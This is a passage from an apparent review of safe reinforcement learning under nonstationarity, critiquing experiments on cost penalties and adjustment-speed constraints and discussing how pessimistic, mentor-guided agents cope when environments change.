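Slow agents look safe on the running tasks because a robot that barely moves can't break a speed limit. The arm results also vary widely between runs, and the standard deviation of CPO's cost is larger than its mean. Spilling the coffee didn't end the episode. The agents were also told exactly when each task changed, and an agent that has to detect the change itself would probably do worse.

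Coursey and colleagues found that moving the cost penalty from the reward to the training loss produced exactly the same figures as PPO with EWC and no penalty. They suggest that the penalty was too weak. But if the added term is just the recorded cost, it doesn't depend on the network's weights, so a penalty of any size would have no effect on training.

The experiment shows that an agent can lose the skill of following a rule even when the rule is still in its objective. This differs from the loss of competence that the narrowing argument describes, which the experiment doesn't test because none of these agents is pessimistic about what it hasn't tried.

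### Adjustment speed

One of the methods described earlier tightens an agent's limits when it forecasts a change too fast for the agent to handle. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) builds its method around this check. The agent summarizes current conditions as a list of numbers, forecasts that list ten updates ahead, and measures the distance between the two. If the distance exceeds the agent's *capacity*, a threshold based on past shifts after which it recovered safe behaviour in time, the agent becomes stricter about which actions it allows, in proportion to the excess. It can also penalize risky actions during training.

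The test was again a simulated motorway merge, with 20,000 training steps and ten random seeds. Traffic conditions changed with probability 0.5 at every step.

| Version | Violations in the 1,000 steps after a change | Worst 1,000-step stretch | Violations 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 6.9% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Training penalty only | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
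| Stricter actions only | 5.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Both | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

All three versions reduced violations, but the table is weak evidence about recovery from a change. The environment changes every two steps on average, so the 1,000 steps after any change include about 500 others. The table is also inconsistent. The first column is defined as the average over 1,000-step stretches and the second as the worst such stretch, but in the two middle rows the average is higher than the worst, which is impossible. Tomashevskiy also doesn't fully analyse task performance, so it's unclear whether the safer cars still merged well.

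### The pessimists' reply

Defenders of pessimism can answer that the narrowing argument applies to a crude pessimistic agent. Each world-model in Cohen and Hutter's agent predicts from the entire history, so the agent works without a window. "B's reward is 0.40 until round 5,000 and 0.80 afterwards" is a single world-model that never changes. The theorem that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor therefore covers changing environments. The agent can also get out of a narrow set of choices by asking its mentor.

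The reply is correct, but the theorem's limitations matter more when the environment changes. If the mentor ignores B's rise, the agent may ignore it too. The theorem holds only in the limit, so B may have fallen again before the agent catches up. The theorem also requires the agent's models to include the true environment with all its future changes.

Asking the mentor less and less often is a weakness here too. After a change, an agent that asks in 1 per cent of rounds takes about 100 rounds on average to consult the mentor, and one that asks in 0.01 per cent takes about 10,000. Plaut and colleagues guarantee that the rate of asking goes to zero, which is desirable when the mentor follows one fixed policy. But if the mentor keeps adapting, an agent that has almost stopped asking will copy outdated advice.

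### When caution and competence are compatible

A pessimistic agent can keep up if change is slow enough for old records to stay useful. If the designer knows that no option's mean can move by more than 0.0001 per round, C's lower bound falls only from 0.414 to 0.314 over 1,000 rounds, which is still high enough for the agent to leave A when A falls to 0.30. If the means can move by 0.01 per round, the old record of C gives no useful lower bound after 42 rounds.

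An agent can cope with faster change if its safe actions are informative. In the setting that Fei and colleagues study, the agent learns after each step what reward every other action would have brought, so it can see B's reward rise while it is still choosing A. They prove that dynamic regret then grows only as √T if the rewards change slowly. However, their agent still has to learn where its actions lead by taking them, and it is optimistic about those outcomes.

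Without such feedback, the agent needs a mentor who keeps up with the changes, and it must keep asking that mentor as often as the changes require.

The remaining option is to test somewhere safe, such as in a simulator or a small trial where failures do no lasting damage. In the running example, once B's reward has risen to 0.80, a pessimist with a window of 1,000 rounds needs 32 test trials to prefer B. An optimist with the same window tries B about as many times per 1,000 rounds while B is still bad, but does so in the real environment. The test environment has to change along with the real one. A simulator built before B's reward rose will keep returning 0.40, and the pessimist will stay with A because its data are recent but wrong.
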